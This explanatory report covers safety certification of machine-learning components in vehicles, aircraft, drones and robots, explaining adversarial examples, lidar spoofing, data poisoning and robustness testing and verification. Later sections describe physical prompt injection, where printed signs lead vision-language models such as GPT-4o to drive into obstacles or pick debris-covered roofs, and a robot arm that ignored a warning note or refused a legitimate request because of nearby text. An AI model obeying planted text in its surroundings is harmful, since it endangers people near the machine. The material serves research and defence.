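# Requiring explainability and adversarial robustness testing for AI in safety-critical physical systems

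## Why does ordinary safety certification not fit learned components?

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as a car, an aircraft, an infusion pump or a power grid. Such a system, or a part of it, is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. The maker of a safety-critical product has to gather evidence that it is acceptably safe, and in some sectors an authority reviews that evidence before the product goes into use. These procedures developed around hand-written software. Many newer products also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data (machine learning) rather than from hand-written rules.

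One response is to also require the makers of such products to explain how a learned component reaches its outputs and to test it regularly with inputs designed to mislead it. The case for either requirement depends on what the older procedures achieve and where they stop working.

One example is a camera system that recognises road signs and sets a car's speed. A neural network turns the pixel values of an image into a score for each kind of sign through a long series of multiplications and additions. Millions of numbers, called weights, determine the scores. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them on labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Ordinary software then takes the sign with the highest score and adjusts the car's speed accordingly.

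### How conventional certification works

Ordinary safety certification starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong (the camera misses a stop sign, or the car mistakes a 30 sign for an 80) and estimate how often each failure would happen and how bad it would be. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee, defines risk as a function of the frequency and severity of harm, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates. The possible harm also determines a component's assurance level, which sets how much evidence the component needs. In the committee's examples, traffic lights at a junction could need the lowest of four levels and an airliner's electronic flight controls the highest.

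Technical standards set out the grades and the evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in industry, uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles and grades components from ASIL A to ASIL D. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the failure rate for ASIL D as one in 100 million hours. DO-178C covers aircraft software, with levels from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Such standards are often accepted routes to legal approval rather than law themselves. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes an acceptable means of compliance but "not the only means", which leaves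 room for other evidence.

Under DO-178C, developers record how each requirement leads to code and tests. For example, a programmer could write this rule for the car: if the recognised limit is below the current speed, start braking within one second. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, a programmer turns those into source code, and testers write tests for each requirement. A reviewer can use these records to find the code and test for any requirement, or the reason for any line of code. The testers also measure code coverage, the share of the program that their tests ran. A line that no test ran points to either a missing test or a function that isn't in the requirements.

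No one can test every input, even for a simple program. The chain makes a limited number of tests persuasive because a reviewer can see how the program handles inputs that were not tested.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain has to start with a written requirement, and nobody knows how to write a usable one for recognition. "The camera shall recognise stop signs" doesn't translate into a statement about pixels, which are the network's only input. The National Academies' committee has the same problem specifying that an image contains a car, and observes that a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification. These examples are always an incomplete specification, since nobody can photograph every sign in every light.

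Even if the maker accepts the photographs as the requirement, a reviewer who looks for the code that recognises a stop sign will find none. A network's source code holds general instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same code could sort X-rays if it had different weights. The ability to recognise signs is spread across the weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, review each objective of DO-178C and conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives, because people cannot map automatically tuned weights to particular functions.

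*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to non-determinism, because a system that samples its outputs may respond differently to the same input. That applies to chatbots, but much less to the sign camera. Once its weights are frozen after training, the same image should give the same scores every time. The problem is that a slightly different image can change the output. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that searches for inputs on which networks go wrong. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road scene, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture.

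This also undermines code coverage. Testers rely on coverage because they assume that one input can stand in for others that run through the same part of a program, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out. But in a typical network, practically every image runs through the same code. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units.

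Pei and colleagues proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code. But a few inputs are usually enough for high neuron coverage, and according to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, various studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs that a network misclassifies. The studies did find a positive correlation when the test set included adversarial inputs, so neuron coverage has some value, but it is not an adequate substitute for code coverage.

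The remaining method is to test the component on a sample of photographs that were not used in training and count the errors. The resulting error rate holds for conditions that resemble the sample, but may not hold for others. The National Academies' committee expects that a system trained on stop signs in ordinary conditions would have difficulty with signs in harsh ones. A system can also learn to rely on incidental features of its training data. One classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background. A system that recognizes road signs might likewise come to depend on the pole under the sign, score very well in tests, and then fail in a town that mounts its signs on walls.

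Even good accuracy scores are poor by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies' committee compares 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, with a common baseline of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The error rates differ by a factor of thirty million. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet errors are counted per photograph, while failure rates in safety standards are usually counted per hour of operation, and a car films the same sign many times as it approaches. But those frames share the same fog and dirt, so their errors tend to occur together. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

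### How far the old methods still reach

Certification is still possible in some cases. Dmitriev and colleagues showed in 2022 that a neural network can meet every objective of DO-178C at Level D, the lowest level that has any. They treated the trained network as a set of detailed, low-level software requirements. Level D has no objectives for that layer, so the missing traceability does not prevent compliance. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it mainly shows that Level D never required very detailed evidence.

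The later case study *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) presents an aircraft system similar to the road-sign camera, which reads the signs along taxiways and runways. The assurance level depends on how the system's output is used. If the system only informs the pilot, who is still looking out of the window, it can have Level D. If it can trigger automatic braking, it needs Level C, and if it steers the aircraft without a pilot, it needs Level B or A. The same applies to the car, where a misread speed limit matters much less if it is only displayed on the dashboard than if the car obeys it.

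For Level C, the team used two networks with different designs, developed by different people in different programming languages and trained on images from two different flight simulators. A simple monitor lets an output through only when both networks identify the same sign in roughly the same place. The team argues that this allows the whole system to reach Level C while each network meets only Level D. One of the networks scored 100% average precision on its test images, but those also came from a simulator, so the study doesn't show how the pair would perform at a real airport.

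Above that level, this route is not currently available. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that standard verification methods are insufficient at higher criticality. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* does not, for now, accept learned components that contain items at Levels A or B. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component, a step the runway-sign design appears to depend on. Conventional methods therefore stop being sufficient roughly where a learned component begins to control the vehicle.

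### What a maker would have to show instead

If nobody can inspect the rule that the network follows, the evidence has to describe how the network behaves and under which conditions. The declared conditions in which a system or component is designed to work are called its operational design domain. For the car, this might be paved roads in certain countries, by day and by night, in anything short of heavy snow. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote their domain as requirements for the training and test images. They specified three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, a distance of 10 to 16 metres from the sign, and ranges for the camera's height and sideways position.

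Defining a car's operating domain is easier than building a car that can detect when it has left that domain. The National Academies' committee warns that the detector may also be a learned component, with errors of its own. For example, a camera system that misreads signs in fog may also be bad at recognising fog.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change, for example because of rain, glare or a scratched lens. Adversarial robustness is the ability to do so when an attacker has chosen the inputs. EASA treats adversarial inputs as one of several adverse conditions under robustness. The distinction still matters because a component can perform well in rain and snow but fail when it encounters a sticker designed to fool it.

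Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable and correct information about how a system reached its output. EASA divides it by audience, and an explanation that suits one audience can be useless to the other. Operational explainability serves the person using the system, at the time of use. For example, a dashboard might tell the driver that the car is slowing down because it has read a 30 sign. Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, before or after use. They have more time and want more detail, such as which parts of the image raised the score for "30" and whether the pole was among them.

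### Accident and attack

The usual risk estimate multiplies how often a failure happens by how severe it is, which gives little guidance when an attacker controls how often it happens. Pei and colleagues describe an accidental failure in which a Tesla on autopilot crashed into a trailer because the system failed to recognise its white side against a bright sky. Such a combination of circumstances is rare, and a hazard analysis can at least try to estimate its frequency. But someone who has found an image that the network misreads can print it and put it up at a junction, so that an otherwise very rare input appears in front of every passing car.

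Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidents and security engineers with attackers, but a doctored road sign doesn't fit neatly into either field. EASA defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability of networks and information systems. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can make a car drive through a junction without touching any of its computers, while every component works as built. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers vehicles that work as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities, as well as foreseeable misuse. This usefully extends the older focus on faults, but the standard still starts from the limits of the system rather than from an opponent looking for them.

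### The two proposed duties

Requiring explainability is meant to compensate for the lost traceability between requirements and code. A reviewer can't read a learned component's code to see why the car brakes at a stop sign, but an explanation method might show that the network responds to the red octagon and not to the pole. The National Academies' committee wants learned components to provide such explanations so that engineers can catch shortcuts, such as identifying bears by the snow behind them. It also wants errors to be traceable to the training data behind them or to a departure from the operational domain, which an accident investigator would need.

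Requiring adversarial testing addresses the weaknesses of coverage and sample-based testing. An ordinary test set measures how the camera performs on typical signs, while an adversarial test searches for the worst sign that an attacker with specified capabilities could produce. The committee says that verification teams must test each learned component this way, using automated searches and attack data they design themselves. The tests need repeating because makers retrain their components as new kinds of signs and vehicles appear, and because attackers develop more sophisticated methods, so even an unchanged component can pass one year and fail the next.

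Neither explainability nor adversarial testing is a settled requirement, and the committee does not draft a legal duty for either. Its report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. The committee finds that new standards, regulations and testing methods are needed, both across sectors and within each of them, and that existing government guidance cannot by itself meet the demands of safety-critical systems. It also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. Some of its members emphasize other measures. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, Dietterich, who worked on the study, expects learned components to keep making mistakes and calls for designs with enough redundancy to notice a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup.

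## How can someone make a physical AI system misread the world?

Researchers looking for faults produced the darkened road picture that made a steering network turn towards the guardrail. An attacker can run much the same search to cause failures. Both searches produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong.

### How the search works

During training, a program works out for every weight in the network whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and then shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. The attacker reuses this calculation but leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels, in the direction that makes the error grow. Written as a formula, the attacker looks for

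$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image and *y* is its correct label, such as "stop". The change to the pixels is δ, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker is able or willing to make. The network is *f* and its weights are θ, so the inner bracket is the network's output for the altered image. The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change in Δ that gives the largest loss. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45", the attacker replaces *y* with that label and makes the loss as small as possible.

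Δ is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. In digital experiments, Δ often limits how much each pixel can change, so that people don't notice the attack. For an attacker using a sticker, Δ allows any printable colour inside the sticker and no change outside it. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can use them to calculate how best to change the input. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, and has to query the model many times or build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers.

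Researchers have no single agreed explanation for why such changes exist. Part of the explanation is that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, and for small changes to the image, the network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of those numbers. If an attacker shifts every number by an invisible amount, each in the harmful direction, the effects all push the score the same way, while the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the pixels count about equally, the attacker's change moves the score about 350 times as far as the noise does. So a network can work well on a grainy picture and still fail on one that looks clean to a person. Another explanation is that training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people ignore and an attacker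 can add or remove.

### From pixels to stickers

An attacker at the roadside has to alter something the car's camera sees, because they can't edit the camera's pixels directly. The alteration has to keep working as the car approaches, from several angles, in sun and shade, even after printing shifts its colours and the lens blurs it. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera. The attacker also can't control the background, which changes as the car moves.

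Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for a single change that would make a classifier misread a sign, on average, across many photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the change to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The result was a set of black and white stickers that looked like graffiti.

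Researchers altered a real stop sign to make a neural network read it as "speed limit 45". The network, which they had trained on 17 common American signs, misread it this way from all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested. It did the same in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone camera on a car approaching at up to 20 mph. But the researchers had full access to the network, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign sat where the network expected it. When they varied the crop at random, the network read "speed limit 45" in about 70% of cases, though it still failed to read "stop" in about 90%.

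A real car has to find a sign in the scene before it can classify it, and critics soon pointed this out. One reply gave its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts several cases in which one team declared physical attacks impractical and another then produced one. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. After that it was hard to argue that physical attacks were impossible, but nobody knew how many cars they would work on.

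### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent cars of popular brands and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They reproduced the three published sign-hiding methods that had already worked, in physical tests, on networks other than the ones the attacks were built on. They built each attack on two different substitute networks. Not every car recognises both stop signs and speed limits, so they tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each.

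Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. The researchers informed its manufacturer but did not name the company. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three slow runs on a sunny afternoon can't show how a car behaves in traffic, but the gap between the two rates is too large to attribute to chance.

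The researchers found one possible reason why so few attacks worked. In three of the four cars, the software stores a sign once it has recognised it and clears it only when the car has passed. The researchers showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still responded as though the sign were there.

This makes it much harder to hide a sign than to fake one. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign. An attack that hides the sign has to succeed all ten times, so even with a 90% success rate at each chance, it works in only 35% of approaches. Planting a false sign takes only one success, so a 10% success rate at each chance is enough in 65% of approaches. Real camera frames are not independent, but hiding a sign is still harder. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks on this basis,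 some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less.

Stored signs can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled stores signs and the only car that doesn't store them resisted every attack. Differences between the substitute networks and the commercial ones probably help protect the cars too. This protection depends on keeping the commercial networks secret, and researchers disagree about how long it lasts. Eykholt and colleagues expected attackers to reverse-engineer a vehicle's model, while the team that tested the four cars knew of no general way to do so.

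### From a wrong output to a crash

An attack on a car's object detector causes harm only if the error gets through the other software that usually sits between the detector and the brakes. Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next, so that a car ahead isn't lost when the camera misses it once. Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. A planner then decides whether to brake.

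In an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that fool a stop-sign detector also make a car run stop signs. They filmed printed attack signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, recorded how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, and used those miss rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack succeeded 71% of the time against the detector alone. Yet in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign.

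The reason was the distance at which the attacks worked. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack was effective far from the sign, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, and the tracker had locked on before the car had to brake. The surrounding software had defeated attacks designed without taking it into account, but when the researchers designed an attack with the car's braking distance in mind, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

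Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 had been tried against a system with sensor fusion. A camera may still detect an object that an attacker deletes from the lidar data, so many of the other 55 attacks could be weaker against a complete vehicle. Simple design choices can also defeat attacks. For example, Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, doesn't predict the path of an object that is barely moving, so an attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car would fail.

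The same software can also make a small error worse. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the "motorcycle" as a new object and discarded the car's history. With so little history for the new object, the system did not predict where it would go, so the planner had no forecast for the car.

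An attacker can fire laser pulses at a car's lidar sensor to create false obstacles or erase real ones, which can change how the car drives. This is difficult, and in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers found that simply replaying earlier spoofing signals created no obstacle in the Apollo driving software. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a spoofing device from about 110 metres away at a car approaching at up to 60 km/h on a closed road. They hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

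That car only carried the lidar, and nothing acted on its output. To test the whole chain from sensor to driving, Sato and colleagues used a small self-driving vehicle running the open-source system Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car during one, though at only 5 km/h. In a separate test, the attack created a nonexistent wall in the lidar data, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

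These results come from tests on a straight, flat road, in which the attackers knew the height of the sensor and used expensive equipment. The vehicle that crashed used an older type of lidar. Some newer lidars mark their pulses so they can recognise their own reflections. At 60 km/h, a refined attack on one of these hid the pedestrian completely until the vehicle was about 40 metres away, but it succeeded only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of scans at that range even without an attack, so the attack had little measurable effect there.

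Drones that follow a person can be attacked more directly. Such a drone draws a box around its target and judges distance by the size of the box. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that made the tracking network lock on to a small part of the umbrella. This shrank the box, so the drone kept approaching even though it was already at the right distance. They flew three commercial models ten times each. The DJI Neo crashed in 60% of its flights and the HoverAir in 80%. The more advanced DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but in 60% of flights it came within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter models lack a check on the tracker that the Mini has. Without a second source of information to check the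 box against, a controller acts on the tracker's error.

### Robots that read

Many newer robots and experimental vehicles decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Because the model can read signs its designers never anticipated, an attacker can also write instructions for it. Instead of calculating a pattern, the attacker may only need to place ordinary words where the camera can see them.

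Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed a small robotic vehicle in front of an obstacle and asked AI models, using photographs taken in varied light and positions, whether to stop or proceed. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 93% with the sign beside the obstacle. The error rate for InternVL, an open model, rose from 17% without a sign to between 42% and 54% with one. In one case, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as an indication that it was safe.

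The same team tested a drone in simulation that had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers added a sign to the debris-covered one, which it then chose in 92% of runs. Not every sign works, and with one driving model, the same text failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another. Overall, the wording mattered more than the colours, and Burbano and colleagues used an automated search over both.

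Plain notes succeed less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot's workbench with one of 20 misleading notes on it and asked three models how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note for comparison, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates count bad plans, which the robot arm never carried out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its successors may behave differently, given the nearly sixfold spread between models.

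Other experiments leave out the camera as well. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), researchers inserted the hostile text directly into the model's description of its surroundings, so they regard their success rates as an upper bound.

In the sorting task, Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences: telling the models to ignore any written text, having a second query check the plan, and masking the text in the image. Each substantially reduced the attacks. But a robot that ignores all writing will also ignore a warning. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm run by GPT-4o that picked up a toy despite a handwritten note saying the paint was wet. The same arm refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". A road vehicle has the same difficulty when a worker holds up a handwritten sign,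 because it can't check who wrote it.

### Tampering with the training data

All these attackers alter what a finished model receives. In data poisoning, the attacker instead alters the training data so that the model learns a fault, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points to one possible route in *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022). Manufacturers improve their models with data from cars on the road, so someone who corrupts that data could spread a fault to many vehicles through the next software update, whereas a doctored road sign affects only the cars that pass it.

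### Is the threat mostly academic?

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, and several reported their findings to the manufacturers. None is a documented case of someone using an adversarial example to injure a person or wreck a vehicle in ordinary use. JRC also described successful attacks on commercial vehicles in controlled settings. The crashes it listed involved no attacker. In one, in Taiwan in 2020, a car on automated driving hit an overturned truck whose white roof its cameras may have mistaken for an overexposed patch of the scene. These sources can't establish how rare malicious attacks are, because they are experiments and short overviews rather than incident registers.

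A sceptic can still make a good case that engineers should spend their time on fog, glare and white trucks, which have already been involved in crashes, rather than on deliberate attacks. Most published sign attacks failed on the commercial cars, and in simulation the first round of attacks caused no violations. The lidar device is expensive and has to stand beside the road. Anyone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign, which works on human drivers too.

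The sceptic is largely right about sign stickers and today's cars, but the argument is weaker as a forecast. The absence of known attacks reflects how many people have tried and how many were caught, so we can't infer from it how a component would respond to a capable attacker. Some attacks would also be hard to recognise afterwards. The lidar attacker's beam is invisible, and someone who shows a message on a screen can delete it once the vehicle has reacted. An investigator might then see only a perception failure like the one in Taiwan.

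Attackers' motives can also change. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might choose lidar spoofing over throwing rocks because it would discredit self-driving services. The failure of published attacks doesn't reliably predict how later ones will do, as researchers found with the simulated car once they took its braking distance into account.

The rarity of past attacks is therefore more reassuring for some products than for others. An attacker gains little by fooling a car that only displays the speed limit to an attentive driver. A drone that steers by a single camera is much more exposed, and so is a robot that acts on whatever text it reads. To fool the robot, an attacker may need only a printer and a few guesses at the wording.

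## How is adversarial robustness tested, and what does a result prove?

Attacks that worked in one study often failed on other products, so a manufacturer can't tell how well a component resists attacks without testing it. The manufacturer can attack the component and count the failures, prove mathematically that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, or derive a guarantee from how consistent the component's output stays when random noise is added to its input. Each of these results holds only for a stated threat model.

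### What a threat model has to state

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a vocabulary for threat models. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether they happen during training or after deployment. The goal can be to cause wrong outputs, make the system unavailable or extract private information. Capabilities range from querying a finished model to controlling its training data or source code. Someone who alters a road sign to cause a wrong output controls only the input to a finished model. NIST calls this an evasion attack. The vocabulary is voluntary guidance and does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

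The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST considers black-box attacks the most realistic, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers still prefer white-box attacks, in which the attacker also knows about any defences, because the result then doesn't depend on the model or its defences staying secret. The sign experiments on commercial cars did not test an attacker who had the networks' weights.

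For images, the threat model must also limit how much the attacker can change the image. An L∞ limit caps the change to each colour value, so the attacker may alter the whole picture but only faintly. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treating each as a list of numbers, so the attacker can make a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. An L0 limit caps the number of pixels that change. An L∞ limit of a few brightness steps rules out stickers, because a sticker changes a small area by much more than that.

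A good score under one limit on the attacker is weak evidence of robustness under another. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with their correct labels. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this defence holds up under attack, but its protection does not transfer across threat models. Real attackers may also ignore the limits that researchers usually study. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among them, researchers found 100 adversarial examples that attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

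### Attacking the component

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, carries out the attacker's search for the largest loss in small steps. Under an L∞ limit, each step is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_i), y))\big)$$

The attacker moves every colour value by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss. If the total change to any value exceeds the limit, the projection, Proj, reduces that change to the limit. The attacker may take a thousand steps, and can start again from another random point if the label hasn't changed. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

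Testers repeat this for every image in a test set and report the robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This figure is an upper limit, because a better attack could succeed on images where this one failed.

A single attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so testers use suites of attacks. The best known, AutoAttack, combines several white-box and black-box attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank image classifiers. One entry, a 2019 model, has 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The best model in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a tracker of benchmark results, reaches 71.1% on the same test, though the tracker lists only three models, so the actual record may be higher. Even that model misclassifies about 29% of these small,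 fairly easy images, either because an attack succeeds or because it gets them wrong without one.

### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Researchers have repeatedly overestimated their defences because they tested them with attacks that those defences happened to block. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts how other researchers broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, then seven of the nine defences at a 2018 conference, and then another thirteen. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe breaking those thirteen in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They had picked them from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas.

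Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences. Developers had already tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, on almost all of them. But many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit theirs. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, in simpler attacks than the developers had tried, and found that most of the defences added no robustness. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

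One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how a defence can look stronger than it is. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly. Projected gradient descent relies on the slope of the loss, but with such abrupt changes, the slope at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away. The attack therefore fails even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can find them with a method that doesn't use the slope, such as a black-box attack that tries many changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

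A defence can be broken within hours. The attack in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break, which was not unusual.

For a safety-critical component, passing AutoAttack is a minimum. People who know the component and its defences then have to try to break it. The result of this second test is hard to standardise because it depends on the attackers' skill and the time they spent, as well as on the component.

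### Automating the attacker

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since tested whether language models can write working attacks on published image defences without help, and judged the task hard but not intractable for the models of the time.

A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised new white-box attack algorithms that clearly outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods. The agents started with a library of known attacks and a fixed computing budget, then proposed, implemented, tested and tried to improve their own methods without human involvement. They did much worse without the library, so they were mostly building on human ideas.

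These attacks were on language models, which are a different target from a camera in a moving car. But the agents' method needs little more than a score to optimize, and attacks on image classifiers can also be scored. If the approach carries over, expert attacks will become easier for both testers and criminals to produce, and test results will go out of date sooner.

### Proving a property for every permitted input

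Formal verification covers all permitted inputs at once, which avoids the risk that a better attack will find a failure the earlier attacks missed. A toy network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, shows how. It has two neurons of a widely used type that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the output is their sum. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5.

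Testing a thousand values of *x* without finding a violation would still leave the values in between unchecked. A verifier instead passes the whole interval through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it doesn't account for the two neurons never being active together. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, the second neuron gives 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the sum is also at most 1. The requirement therefore holds for every *x* in the interval.

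Bound propagation calculates such ranges layer by layer, and branch and bound splits the problem into cases when the ranges are too loose. The best current tools combine the two, but each neuron that might be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes the general problem as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

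The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that splits a neuron into cases only when necessary, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is, roughly, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

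Here the verifier proves something engineers want to know. The inputs are physical quantities, so people can write down a requirement that covers every encounter of that kind. No such written requirement exists for stop signs, so for a camera the verifier has to start from a particular photograph and prove that no change within the limit alters its label. Each photograph needs its own proof, which is useless if the original label is wrong.

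Even for ACAS Xu, proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft will stay apart, since every turn changes the network's next input. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for this harder problem, in which tools verify the network together with the moving system it controls.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. The task is now familiar enough that MathWorks uses it as a worked example for commercial engineering software, in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

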